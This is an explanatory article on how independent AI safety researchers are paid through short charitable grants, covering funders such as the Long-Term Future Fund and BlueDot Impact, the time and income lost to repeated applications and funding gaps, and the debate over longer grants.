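# The time cost of repeated grant applications for independent AI safety researchers

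## How independent AI safety researchers are paid

Independent AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and they work without an employer. Most people in the field draw a salary from an AI company, a university or a nonprofit. Independent researchers usually live on a personal grant from a charitable fund. The grant commonly lasts six months or a year. To continue, they must then find another funder or win a renewal, which is a further grant that requires a new application and a review of past work. If the next grant starts late, they have a funding gap, a period with no grant income. Some researchers think this cycle takes time away from research and drives good people out. Funders reply that short grants let them check the work and move money to better uses.

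### Why some people work alone

Grants suit researchers whose ideas no employer has asked for, because applicants propose their own research instead of joining an employer's programme, as they usually would in a job. Alexander Turner, who has worked on the mathematics of why AI systems might seek power, received several successive grants from the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that made small grants to individuals from 2017 until August 2026. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who assessed him, disagreed quite strongly with his choice of direction. Habryka still ranked the grants among the fund's best of recent years because Turner kept finding more than he had expected, according to *April 2023*, the LTFF's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

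Others would take a job if they could get one. Adam Shimi finished a doctorate in distributed computing in 2020 and wanted to join an organisation, but found few openings during the pandemic. The LTFF gave him $60,000 for a year of independent work while he looked. His assessor, Adam Gleave, wrote in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) that he sets a fairly high bar for long-term independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation. Shimi's research experience helped his case, as did an hour a week of informal mentoring from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. Two years later another LTFF manager, Thomas Larsen, urged the applicant Joseph Bloom to try for jobs at safety organisations because he thought people generally get more done there. Larsen funded him anyway, since he thought the competition would probably keep Bloom from getting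 one.

A third group consists of software engineers, physicists and mathematicians who work independently only temporarily. They need some months of pay while they learn the field and produce something to show an employer.

### What a grant must cover

A $50,000 grant is worth less than a $50,000 salary, though how much less depends on where the grantee lives. An employer typically handles payroll tax and often contributes to health insurance, disability cover and a pension. A grantee is closer to a freelancer and must work out whether the tax office treats the money as ordinary or business income, whether to set up a company, and whether to ask for payment in instalments across tax years. Funders mostly leave these questions to the grantee. BlueDot Impact, a British organisation that began by running AI safety courses, offers one of the main grant programmes now open to individuals. Its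 terms, *Career Transition Grants*, describe the money as neither a salary nor a payment for services. BlueDot issues no American tax forms and gives no tax advice.

The LTFF offered no health insurance, office or operations support, and grantees sometimes needed separate funding for computing. For example, it gave Andrei Alexandru $11,300 to pay for fine-tuning language models for a single project.

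The LTFF's usual starting point for a stipend was about 70% of what the applicant would earn for similar work in industry. Habryka thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than employees to cover insurance, payroll taxes and administration. Under the 70% rule, a researcher who could earn $150,000 in industry would get $105,000. If that figure includes no extra for self-employment, it is roughly equivalent to an employee's salary of $75,000 to $87,500, or a little over half the industry wage. Bergal and colleagues defend the discount as a way to save money and deter people who want an easy income, but concede that a stipend often offers less financial security than a job.

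Besides money, prospective grantees have to consider whether they could live on one-year grants for a whole career or should treat them as a stepping stone to a post at a think tank. Funders may be unable to promise several years of support, even if they want to, because the people who judge applications may change from one year to the next. A recent graduate may not mind this uncertainty, but someone in mid-career with children and a mortgage has much more reason to, and may sensibly decide not to rely on grants.

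### One grant from start to finish

BlueDot's career grant follows the usual sequence. The applicant sends samples of recent work, a list of milestones, a budget, and an explanation of how the work could reduce the risk of catastrophe. Staff first decide whether the request belongs in this programme or another. If it looks promising, they read the samples, may contact a referee or an outside expert, and interview some applicants about any remaining concerns. At the LTFF, one fund manager handled each application and adjusted its budget. The fund's chair and the director of EA Funds, which ran the fund, then reviewed the amount. The median response time was 29 days in the period that Bergal and colleagues cover. The fund accepted 37% of all applications, or half of those that passed a quick initial screening.

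Legal checks come next. BlueDot cannot send money to 23 countries, including India and China. Staff at Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, recommend grants to an outside funding partner, which does its own due diligence. Nearly every grant that reaches this stage goes through. In 2023, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, estimated that the stage took about a month, or three to six months or more for especially complicated grants. Those estimates mostly concern organisations, so they are only a rough guide for individuals.

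Researchers can also wait to be paid after a grant is approved. The LTFF decided in April 2023 to give Turner $220,000 for a year's work and had still not paid him when it wrote up its decisions that summer.

After receiving a grant, researchers must send the funder progress reports on what they have done and how they have spent the money. Reporting requirements vary a lot between funders. Coefficient Giving may ask for occasional updates, while BlueDot Impact wants a brief update every week, regular conversations with a member of staff, and a short final report on what the grantee produced, what they learned and what they will do next. A grantee who finds a full-time job partway through returns any unspent money.

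When a grant ends, the funder may renew it. Coefficient Giving starts a new investigation when an eligible grant is close to ending. Renewal is awkward to time on a short grant. The LTFF's successor quotes six to eight weeks for a reply, and payment takes longer, so a researcher with six months' money who wants to avoid a funding gap needs to reapply after about four months. The funder then has only those four months of work to judge, and the researcher will have spent some of that time settling in.

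### Typical sizes and lengths

Between January 2022 and April 2023, the LTFF paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, an average of about $37,000, though the total includes some large grants to organisations and some tiny ones for travel or equipment. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in career grants to 84 people, or about $63,000 each.

Individual grants vary widely. Bloom received $50,000 for six months to study how a small AI model represents its decisions internally. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning agents, received $100,000 over an unusual two-year term. This covered half her stipend, and MIRI paid the other half. Turner had five LTFF grants between 2020 and 2023: two of $30,000, a $31,500 supplement to a university fellowship, $115,411 for a team of five, and the $220,000 already mentioned, which was the first to cover his full-time pay for a year. Grant size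 also depends on location and experience. For six months of work, Iván Godoy in Buenos Aires received $6,000 and Gergely Szucs received $70,000.

### What changed in 2026

For most of its existence, the LTFF was the obvious place for an individual to apply. It began as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to do as much good as possible, and made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to EA Funds. Its grantmaking had already declined before it closed. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a survey of the field by a site that hosts public funding proposals, reports that the LTFF made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, worth $1.2 million. After a pause in its grantmaking that year, EA Funds gave registered charities priority over individuals "for operational reasons".

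The fund closed in August 2026, partly for legal reasons. Grants to individuals, to companies and to work close to politics were awkward for the host charity and took more staff time than their size warranted. The managers had begun limiting themselves to grants the charity could easily handle. They thought the charity's caution was reasonable but no longer wanted to work within it, and several had other projects they considered more valuable.

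EA Funds opened the Transformative AI Fund in its place, with a full-time head and about $1 million to start. Individuals can apply at any time, and EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund* gives the usual grant range as $10,000 to $150,000. The same charity hosts the fund and is trying to make such grants less cumbersome. It is hard to tell whether it has succeeded, because on November 1 the public database still listed none of the new fund's grants. The new fund also has different priorities. In its launch announcement, EA Funds argued that the field is short of organisations and that small early grants help people found them. A researcher who wants to spend a fourth year on the same theoretical problem may still apply, but this argument is not about such researchers.

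The other change was at Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its long-running *Career development and transition funding* programme supported people preparing for or moving into work on catastrophic risks. It covered graduate degrees, unpaid internships and independent study, and accepted applicants from any country. On September 4, 2026, Coefficient Giving transferred the programme to BlueDot, along with a grant to support it. However, BlueDot generally does not pay for master's degrees or doctorates, and it does not fund applicants in 23 excluded countries.

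BlueDot is nonetheless now one of the busiest funders of individuals. Manifund counts 1,276 BlueDot grants worth $9.15 million by November 1, 2026, nearly all from that year and most small. Manifund's own site, where anyone can post a proposal and donors choose what to support, had distributed $7.05 million to about 167 projects in the same year. In September, a German investor, Jan Beckers, committed €50 million over three to seven years to the GTR AI Safety Fund, which takes short proposals from individuals at any career stage and aims to give a first answer within 21 days. ILIAD, which supports basic research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), says it welcomes researchers outside the usual academic routes but does not say how much it gives. Individuals can also apply to Lightcone Commons, a new platform where several funders consider the same applications.

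### Large sums, small openings

An independent researcher in late 2026 has several places to apply, and the field has far more money than it had two years earlier, but very little of that money is available to independent researchers. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and building up the field, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. In August 2026, the month the LTFF closed, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, about ten times what the LTFF gave away in nine years. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

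Only a small share of funding appears to be open to people who apply without an invitation. Manifund estimates that the 13 main funders in its survey expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, of which about $142 million, or 8%, would come from the six it marks as taking general applications. Most of that belongs to Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main round this year went almost entirely to organisations. The other four account for $33 million, less than 2% of the total, and organisations compete for that too. These figures are partly guesswork and count some money twice. Coefficient Giving also has a general application form for work that fits none of its programmes, so the true share may be higher, but it would still be small if it were double.

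Total funding for AI safety could fall. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that major donors hold much of their wealth in AI, and asks what would happen to it if the leading AI companies lost most of their value.

For now, the big funders are shorter of staff than of money. Coefficient Giving names staff time as the main limit on its work, and has responded by making larger grants and approving them faster. A grantmaker who spends a week on a $50,000 stipend could have spent that week on a $5 million grant to a laboratory. Individuals therefore rely on a handful of small funds, two of which, the Transformative AI Fund and the GTR fund, did not exist in their present form before August.

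## The researchers' case: what repeated applications cost

With so few funds open to individuals, a researcher whose grant is running out usually has to approach several at once. In *Any tips on applying for EA funding?*, Eevee (2024) asked for advice on an independent AI safety project. The first tip from Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, was to apply to several funders where possible. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, replied that he could see how this helped the applicant but not why it mattered to a funder. If three funders each have a 30% chance of saying yes and decide independently, the chance of at least one yes is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Funders probably tend to like the same people, so the real gain is smaller, and the applicant has to complete three applications.

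Researchers who complain about this system raise four problems. They spend hours on applications and reports. They wait for answers, sometimes with no income. Some choose work that is easy to explain over work they think is better, and some leave because they cannot plan a life around one-year grants. The hours are the easiest to count, but they are probably not the biggest problem for people who write short applications.

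### Writing applications and reports

The lowest estimate from a researcher comes from John Wentworth's *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* (2021). Wentworth, who lived on LTFF grants, needed about a day to write each application and usually heard back in about a month. He adds that a newcomer should first read widely, settle on a research strategy and publish some posts about it, which might take a few months. The application itself then takes little extra work. Wentworth had already won several grants and knew some of the decision-makers, so a day is probably too low an estimate for other applicants.

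A guest manager at one of the LTFF's sister funds wrote in *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds* that the application form should take under two hours once the applicant has a plan, and that some successful applicants had spent ten minutes on it. The same manager admitted that people often take much longer. By one account, an applicant asked for feedback, held several calls, rewrote the whole application at least once and probably spent more than 30 hours on it. Applicants with a year's income at stake may keep polishing even if fund managers tell them it makes no difference.

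Applying for a grant takes more work than filling in the form. *What I Learned About EA Funding by Trying to Get Some* (2026) describes an application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund that nearly failed three times before any evaluator saw it. The applicant spent a lot of time working out whether Manifund was a crowdfunding site, a fiscal sponsor (a charity that receives a grant on a project's behalf) or both. This applicant may not work on AI safety, but a safety researcher without a charity to receive the grant could easily have the same problem.

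Independent researchers who would rather have a job apply for jobs as well as grants. *Stop Applying And Get To Work* (2025) is by someone who began moving into AI safety full-time in March 2025 and spent most of the first seven months applying for jobs and fellowships.

Progress reports can take almost no time or quite a lot. *Understanding Trust project update* is a brief public note on a year's funded work. The researcher wrote it mainly because Manifund sent a reminder. If each took half an hour, BlueDot's weekly updates would take 26 hours over a year, slightly more than three one-day applications.

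Nobody appears to have surveyed AI safety researchers about how much time they spend on repeated grant applications. The *Survey for alignment researchers* aimed to map the field's ideas and people. One respondent took 30 minutes to complete it and remarked that people who guess how long their own survey will take are always wrong by a factor of two to five. Funders may make the same mistake when they estimate how long their application forms take.

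### How long academics spend

Better data exist for academic scientists, and the figures are much higher. *To Apply or Not to Apply* (von Hippel and von Hippel, 2015) surveyed 195 American astronomers and psychologists. Lead investigators spent an average of 116 hours on a proposal, and their co-investigators spent another 55 hours between them. People who spent longer on a proposal were no more likely to get the money. *Can't We Do Better?* (Schweiger, 2023) estimates that a new proposal in Austria takes about 50 days. It also cites Herbert and colleagues (2013), who found that applicants to Australia's main funder of medical research spent an average of 38 working days on a new proposal and 28 on a resubmission.

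The newest study, *The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026), covers two British research councils. It estimates that applying, reviewing and deciding cost 13% of the value of the grants, and that applicants bore 89% of that cost. Only 11% of the 12,617 people contacted replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply.

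These numbers apply only partly to independent researchers. The astronomers and psychologists asked for $596,000 on average, often for a team, while the average LTFF grant was about $37,000. The difference in application time is much smaller relative to the money. Spending 171 hours to request $596,000 works out to about 17 minutes per $1,000, and spending one eight-hour day on a $37,000 grant works out to about 13. This comparison is rough because a few huge requests raise the academic average, but a short form saves less time per dollar when the grant is also small.

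Most academics keep their salaries while they wait for a grant decision. Respondents to von Hippel and von Hippel's survey also mostly agreed that writing proposals sharpened their scientific thinking. Wentworth makes a similar point about alignment. The field has no settled methods, so he thinks researchers would need to explain their strategy to each other even if no funder asked.

The closest academic comparison is a small Australian funding scheme for health services research, which took short proposals and typically gave A$60,000 to A$75,000. Across four funding rounds, *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* (2015) reports that applicants spent an average of about seven days per proposal, with a median of four or five. Some finished in a day, and one took 48 days. A week per application therefore seems plausible for some independent researchers,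 even with a short form.

The hours also add up across the field because rejected applicants spend them too. Between March 2022 and March 2023, the LTFF received 878 applications and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million, or one grant for every 3.3 applications. If each application took a day and an applicant's time is worth $50 an hour, the total is about 7,000 hours, or roughly four working years, worth about 4% of the money awarded. If each took a week, the total is nearly 20 working years, worth 19% of the money awarded, a larger share than Pollitt and colleagues found in British science. Some of the 878 applications came from organisations, and nobody knows where the true average lies between a day and a week.

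### Waiting and funding gaps

Some applicants to the LTFF waited much longer than its median response time of 29 days. When the fund's chair stepped down in 2023, the mean over its whole history was 54 days, raised by a small number of very slow decisions. Applicants could not tell in advance whether their own decision would be one of the slow ones.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher who mostly reviews medical and nutritional evidence, said that because of funding delays, even a researcher on a one-year grant needs something to show for it after about six months. She made the point in a discussion of Ryan Carey's proposal for longer grants. She had recently applied to Lightspeed Grants, a 2023 programme designed to be fast. She got an answer within a week, but two months later she still had no cheque.

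JJ Hepburn, who ran a charity called AI Safety Support, thinks uncertainty about when a funder will answer does more harm than a slow answer, and lost a lot of sleep over it. In *Uncommon career advice*, Hepburn would rather expect an answer in 90 days and get it in 85 than expect it in 30 and get it in 35. An applicant who knows the date can arrange other work or borrow money, but one who knows only the median cannot tell on day 31 whether to send a reminder, and may worry about annoying the person who decides whether they keep their job.

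AI Safety Support ran out of money while it waited for a decision from the LTFF. Hepburn learned only after announcing the closure that the fund had been short of money itself. A private donor who could have paid for a whole year had held back, mainly because the LTFF had not decided, which the donor took as a sign of doubts about the charity, as Hepburn explains in the comments on *Shutting down AI Safety Support*. Hepburn was also burnt out by then and no longer wanted to run the project, even with full funding. An individual researcher could lose a second funder in the same way.

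The clearest individual case is a researcher who posts as porby. In Carey's discussion, porby described applying rather late after misjudging how much money was available. The application failed, and porby had to stop safety research for a time. This was not a financial disaster, and with six months' warning porby could have coped with a rejection.

Applicants still waiting when the LTFF closed at least did not have to start again. The managers promised them an answer and, with their permission, passed their applications to Lightcone Commons, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026). EA Funds says the replacement fund aims to respond quickly and reliably, but it has had only a few months to show whether it can.

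### A worked example

The arithmetic below compares time spent writing with time spent waiting. Every input is an assumption: the researcher works 1,800 hours a year, in eight-hour days and 40-hour weeks, and each grant requires three applications and a one-day report.

| | One-year grants | Six-month grants |
|---|---|---|
| Each application takes a day | 32 hours a year (1.8%) | 64 hours a year (3.6%) |
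| Each application takes a week | 128 hours a year (7.1%) | 256 hours a year (14.2%) |
| Two-month funding gap after each grant | one-seventh of all time (14.3%) | one-quarter of all time (25%) |

The last row is calculated as *g*/(*L* + *g*), the share of a researcher's time taken up by a gap of *g* months after a grant of *L* months. For a one-year grant and a two-month gap, that is 2/14. With one-day applications, the gap takes about eight times as much time as the writing. Even a gap of four working days takes as much time as a year of forms and reports.

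But few people have a two-month gap after every grant. If it happens after one grant in four, a researcher on one-year grants loses two months in every 50, or 4%. That is still more than twice the time lost to one-day applications, but less than the time lost to week-long ones. The comparison depends on how often gaps occur, and there seem to be no published figures on that. Some researchers also work through a gap on their savings, losing income instead of research time, so the table's figures are too high for them.

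### Work that is easy to explain

Grant applications may also change what people choose to study, which an hour count doesn't measure. Van Nostrand made this argument in *Grant applications and grand narratives* (2023). Lightspeed and the LTFF both asked applicants what impact their project would have on the world. She wanted money for things like testing whether vegans in her community lacked nutrients. She thought this was a good project, but the question made it look small and sad. She felt tempted to claim far more than she believed, and then to give up on the application.

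The pressure also affected her plans. While applying to Lightspeed for money to review the evidence on stimulants, she found herself adding a protocol that people could use to adjust their own medication. She didn't want to develop one, and cut it before submitting. Another time, she wrote only that a project would improve how people in the community reason, and got the money. She felt able to say no more than that because she knew how the judges thought, an advantage newcomers do not have.

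A commenter on Van Nostrand's post replied that every funder wants a lot of impact for its money, so applicants will be tempted to exaggerate in their answers to any question on the form. Careful reviewers can discount the exaggeration. Wentworth expected the LTFF to look very unkindly on applicants who tried to sound prestigious, and quoted Habryka's wish that people would write as if they were emailing him their plans. This is some comfort to applicants who know it, but Van Nostrand complained that they couldn't learn it from the form.

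Another participant in Carey's discussion, rime, considered a researcher who wants a project in the top fraction *p* for both impact and ease of explanation. If the two qualities are unrelated, only *p*² of projects qualify, or one in a hundred when *p* is one-tenth. rime suspects that the qualities sometimes conflict, because projects that are easy to explain are more likely to already attract commercial money.

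The formula shows how few projects qualify, but not how much impact a researcher loses by choosing only from those. Someone with 100 ideas, ten of them easy to explain, loses little if the best of the ten is nearly as good as the best of the hundred. The loss is large if one or two ideas matter far more than all the others, which is roughly what funders assume when they look for rare, big successes.

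There is little direct evidence that any of this has changed AI safety research. Van Nostrand noticed the extra plan and removed it, and her examples come from nutrition and medicine. The LTFF also funded some work that its own managers doubted, including Turner's. But a researcher who drops an idea because it would be hard to explain leaves no record of it, so the lack of examples is only weak evidence against an effect.

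### People who leave

Even a researcher who has won every renewal so far may lose the next one. S.E. Montgomery, a former grantee who also took part in Carey's discussion, said job security was a huge reason for moving away from grant-funded work and had often heard the same complaint from others. Montgomery did not say whether the work was in AI safety.

The risk of losing funding compounds with each renewal. If each yearly renewal has an 80% chance of success, the chance of winning four in a row is 0.8⁴, or 41%. On six-month grants, the same four years require eight renewals, and the chance falls to 17% if the odds each time stay the same. The 80% is a guess, and a good researcher with a loyal funder would do much better.

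A lapse in funding may also be hard to reverse. Von Hippel and von Hippel looked at 50 academics who applied in 2012 and had already heard the result. Of the 35 who had won a grant in the previous three years, 17 succeeded, compared with only one of the other 15. The sample is tiny, and the earlier winners may have been stronger applicants, but funders seem to favour people who already have funding.

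*I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020), one of the most detailed accounts of leaving the field, only partly supports the complaint. Its author, who posts as rmoehn, had nine months of funding during 2019 from Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. He then applied to the LTFF and one other fund, and both turned him down. AI Safety Camp, a research programme, had accepted him and chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he could not find the money to support himself during it, and he went back to software.

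However, rmoehn said that people had treated him well and blamed his own choices. He had jumped between topics, learned the basics of machine learning too late and wasted time until the end of 2019. He had also built too few relationships with people who could vouch for him. A two-year grant might have given him time to fix these problems, or he might have spent the extra year repeating them. He remained partly involved in the field. He later coordinated applications for AI Safety Camp, and his LessWrong profile now points to projects sponsored by Ashgro, which Hepburn set up after AI Safety Support.

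Hepburn's own evidence is about people who had already won funding. After the charity closed, several people got in touch about their experience of applying for AI safety funding. Some had won grants more than once but disliked the process so much that they left their work or the field rather than reapply. One of Hepburn's acquaintances had worked for a year on a grant and then failed to get a second. Hepburn thought "I got fired by someone I have never met" described this better than a rejected application. These accounts may overrepresent bad experiences, because people with better ones had less reason to write to someone who had just closed a charity for lack of money. But people who leave rarely explain why in public, and at least one of those who contacted Hepburn had drafted a post about it and did not feel comfortable publishing it.

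## Whether grants should be longer: security against accountability

Longer grants are the simplest remedy for this insecurity. Carey proposed grants of two to five years for people and organisations with a substantial track record. He had heard that many of them still applied for one year at a time, either because funders had refused them longer grants or because they expected a refusal.

Under Carey's proposal, grantees would write fewer applications and could plan further ahead, and evaluators would have fewer applications to read. He put most weight on career security, and suspected that grantmakers overlook it because they usually have permanent jobs.

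He also thought security might cost funders less than higher salaries or better offices. Some grantees apply every year, have never been refused, and would probably return any money they didn't need. Suppose a funder would renew a researcher's grant each year with probability *q*. If it instead promises three years of funding at the start, the average share of that money it would otherwise have withheld is [(1 − *q*) + (1 − *q*²)]/3. That is 10% for a researcher the funder is nearly sure to renew (*q* = 0.9), but 42% for one it is unsure about (*q* = 0.5).

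### Cheap first grants and strict renewals

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was unsure about many of the people it funded. In a public Q&A in December 2020, Adam Gleave, one of its managers, explained how the fund checked on grantees. Everyone had to report their spending, and anyone who applied for a renewal also got a detailed review. The managers did not review every grant this closely because many were too small to be worth the effort.

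Gleave said the bar for a renewal tended to be higher than for a first grant. The fund knowingly backed projects that would probably fail, in the hope that a few would do extremely well, and did not want to keep paying for the failures. He thought this willingness to take risks was valuable because most employers cannot take such risks when hiring, since firing people hurts morale and trial periods take a lot of supervision.

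Strict renewals let a fund afford to take chances on newcomers. Suppose a fund has ten applicants it cannot tell apart and expects two of them to turn out excellent. It gives each $50,000 for a year, finds the two excellent ones and pays them for two more years. This costs $700,000 and buys six years of excellent research. If the fund had to promise everyone three years at the start, the same money would cover four or five people, about one of them excellent, and buy just under three years of excellent research. A fund that renewed nearly everyone would get much the same result, and would have to be far pickier about first grants. Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) reviewed the economics of research grants in *Designing Scientific Grants* and also concluded that paying in stages encourages grantees to use the money productively.

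The example assumes that a year's work shows who is excellent. If reviewers miss one of the two excellent researchers, the fund still gets more for its money than from three-year grants, but that researcher loses their income and may leave the field. José Luis Ricón thinks reviewers can usually avoid this mistake. In Nintil's *Fund People, not Projects V* (2021), he writes that he cannot think of a long project that nobody could assess along the way. Even a mathematician who has not solved the problem can show partial results and failed approaches to people who have done similar work. He may be right, but a small fund does not always have reviewers with that experience.

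Ricón accepts that short grants can discourage some good projects. A biologist might need five years to build a cheaper laboratory tool and another five to make a discovery with it. The tool alone would look unimpressive, so the biologist may choose a safer project that fits in one grant. Ricón proposes that the researcher describe the whole plan at the start, and that the funder promise the rest of the money if the first part of the work succeeds.

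rime, who also took part in Carey's discussion, would go further and pay motivated people a basic income for several years. rime's reason is that reviewers may fail to recognise work by someone much more competent than they are. But a funder with this problem would also struggle to choose who should get the basic income.

Good work did not guarantee a renewal at the LTFF. The managers also had to believe that working independently was still the grantee's best option. Gleave had a high bar for long-term independent research and preferred to help organisations grow faster. The fund did renew some grants, including those of Robert Miles and Joe Collman, whom it had first funded in 2019. But when a questioner worried that grantees would return to safer jobs for lack of renewals, Habryka said he was worried too and that the fund had not found a great solution.

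### Newcomers, budgets and effort

Austin Chen, a co-founder of Manifund, made the main case against Carey's proposal. Chen argued that a funder who gives all of its $300,000 to one senior person for three years cannot fund a better newcomer in the second or third year. S.E. Montgomery replied that short grants also shut out people, such as parents, those with large mortgages and strong candidates who could get a secure job elsewhere.

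Chen's example exaggerates the long-run loss to newcomers. Suppose a fund receives $300,000 every year and pays each researcher $100,000 a year. One-year grants support three people. If the fund switches to three-year grants paid up front, it can support only one person in the first year and two in the second, but three from the third year onwards. If it would renew four in five researchers each year, one-year grants free up 0.6 of a place a year for newcomers, and three-year grants free up about 0.5, provided that one review after three years is as strict as three yearly reviews combined. Most of the harm comes in the first two years of the switch.

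The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made a similar change in the 2025 financial year. Its grants already lasted several years, but it paid for more of them in a lump sum instead of year by year. Its spending on research projects rose by 3%, but it made fewer new awards, and NIH (2026) says the lump sums were probably part of the reason. The number of researchers winning its standard grant fell from 7,720 to 5,885, according to AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025*. The success rate fell by about the same amount for researchers within ten years of their degree (from 26% to 19%) as for established ones (from 27% to 20%).

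Applications also rose that year, and AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026) describes wider disruption at the agency, so the lump sums explain only part of the fall. Still, the case suggests that funders should decide how long to commit separately from when to pay. A fund can promise three years of support and pay one year at a time, as long as it is confident of having the money later.

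Many small funds don't have that confidence. Chen pointed out that the LTFF and Manifund raised money to spend over the following year, and that donors complained if they seemed to hold on to it for longer. Montgomery thought funders could change this by explaining it well to donors. But James Herbert, another participant, said the Centre for Effective Altruism had briefly offered two-year renewals to people who ran local groups, then scrapped them because its own funding was uncertain.

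The Transformative AI Fund would face the same difficulty, since paying three researchers $100,000 a year for three years would take $900,000 of its initial sum of roughly $1 million. The GTR AI Safety Fund is better placed because its donor has committed money for at least three years. Even so, no funder appears to have announced a multi-year grant to an independent AI safety researcher in 2025 or 2026, and Vanessa Kosoy's two-year LTFF grant is still the clearest example of one. A newcomer who wants several years of security would do better with a funded doctorate, which typically offers three to five years.

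Chen's last objection was that security makes people less productive. He said the safest jobs, in government, universities and big technology companies, seemed to have the lowest output per person. Montgomery asked for evidence and cited research that insecurity harms both productivity and health. Chen also mentioned a freelance designer who had done decent work for him exceptionally fast. None of this settles much, since governments and universities differ from start-ups in many ways besides job security, and a client can judge a design in minutes, while a new idea in alignment theory may take years to prove useful.

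Chen added that most American workers have no long contract either, since their employers can dismiss them at almost any time. A participant called Larks replied that such a job continues by default, while a one-year grant has to be renewed. The grant gives far more legal protection than two weeks' notice, yet many people would prefer the job. Carey agreed, and said that employees usually get angry when asked to reapply for their own jobs.

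### Changing direction

Aaron Scher mostly agreed with Carey but worried that long grants would discourage people from changing projects. A researcher who reapplies every year does about the same paperwork whether they continue or start something new, whereas one with two years left on a grant has a reason to keep their current project even if they have found a better one. Scher had noticed that simply having a grant made him less likely to switch.

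He was not sure this was a bad thing, since people can also switch too often, for example by following a prominent funder's enthusiasm for testing AI models and then moving to policy when that becomes popular. He suggested that funders give people three years of funding and let them change projects along the way. This would remove most of the problem, though the funder would then be judging the person more than the plan.

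Carey accepted that Scher's argument applied to people early in their careers, who are more likely to need to change projects, less likely to have earned several years of funding and, on average, less in need of job security. He thought one-year grants were fine for them but hard to justify for people with significant track records. This distinction also counters much of the LTFF's case, because the fund's strict renewals were most useful for evaluating people it did not yet know.

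### Evidence from universities

Researchers have tested whether longer grants change how academics work, but not whether they help people who live on grants. For *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), Myers and Tham emailed about 132,000 professors at large American research institutions and analysed 4,175 replies. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of $100,000 to $2 million for two to ten years, with the amount and length chosen at random. They then picked the two most important changes the grant would allow from a list of five that included pursuing riskier projects and working faster.

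On average, longer grants did not make professors significantly more likely to choose riskier projects. But doubling a grant's length raised the share choosing risk by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Longer grants also made professors less interested in speed, which partly supports Chen, though slower work may also be more careful. For the modest changes in length that funders usually consider, the effects were only one or two percentage points.

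In a second experiment, Myers and Tham described a shorter grant and asked how much money a longer one would need to offer to be equally attractive. Professors would give up about $57,000, or 7% of the average grant, for each extra year. Nintil discusses an older survey of researchers funded by the National Science Foundation. Nearly all of them thought longer grants would help them pursue high-risk ideas, but when they had to choose, 40% wanted more money and 24% wanted longer grants.

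These preferences probably understate how much independent researchers value longer grants. The professors in the experiment earned an average of $157,000, of which only about $25,000 depended on grants. An extra year gave them more time to spend a research budget, but it would give an independent researcher another year's income. The professors also chose between grants with fixed totals, while Carey wants funders to pay for additional years. The shortest hypothetical grant lasted two years, so the experiment did not test a move from six or twelve months to two years, which would matter most to many independent researchers.

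The result for professors without tenure is harder to apply to independent researchers. Independent researchers have no tenure either, so longer grants might not make them any bolder. But Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors may ignore the length of a grant because their university will judge them on its own timetable. Independent researchers have only their funders to satisfy, so a longer grant might affect them more.

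*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists funded by the NIH. The institute, a charity, tolerates early failure and gives its scientists great freedom. The NIH grants had shorter review cycles, set deliverables and unforgiving renewals. The study weighted the groups to make them more alike and compared how their work changed over time. The Howard Hughes scientists produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate and were more likely to explore new lines of research. They also produced more low-impact papers, as one would expect if they were taking more risks.

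The study is the best evidence that strict renewals can hold good scientists back, but it cannot show how much of the difference came from longer funding, because Howard Hughes grants were also larger and had fewer restrictions. The scientists were already successful, and most had, or could expect, secure university posts. Their experience is relevant to Carey's proposal for people with track records, but it is weak evidence of what would happen if a fund gave three years of funding to someone who had just left a software job.

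### Arrangements in between

Chen agreed with Larks that most full-time workers prefer a job that continues by default, and he suggested grants that also continue by default. Other participants suggested other ways to give researchers more security without a fixed commitment of several years.

| Arrangement | Who bears the risk | What reporting remains |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly grant that continues by default | Mostly the researcher, who could lose it at short notice | Short, regular updates |
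| Long grant with a notice period | The funder during the notice period, the researcher afterwards | Enough for the funder to decide whether to give notice |
| Smaller automatic grant in the second year | Both: the funder must pay something, and the researcher may get much less | A report on the first year, which does not affect the second payment |
| Early word on renewal | The researcher, but with time to prepare | An earlier review of less finished work |
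| Bridge loan | The researcher, or the lender if the researcher cannot repay | The usual reports, plus whatever the lender asks for |

With Chen's monthly grants, the funder and researcher would agree roughly on what the work should produce, and regular updates would replace full applications. Elizabeth Van Nostrand could imagine being really happy with this, but only with a good grantmaker, and those are scarce. A monthly grant formally guarantees funding for less time than a one-year grant, so researchers would feel safer only once they had seen that the funder rarely stopped paying.

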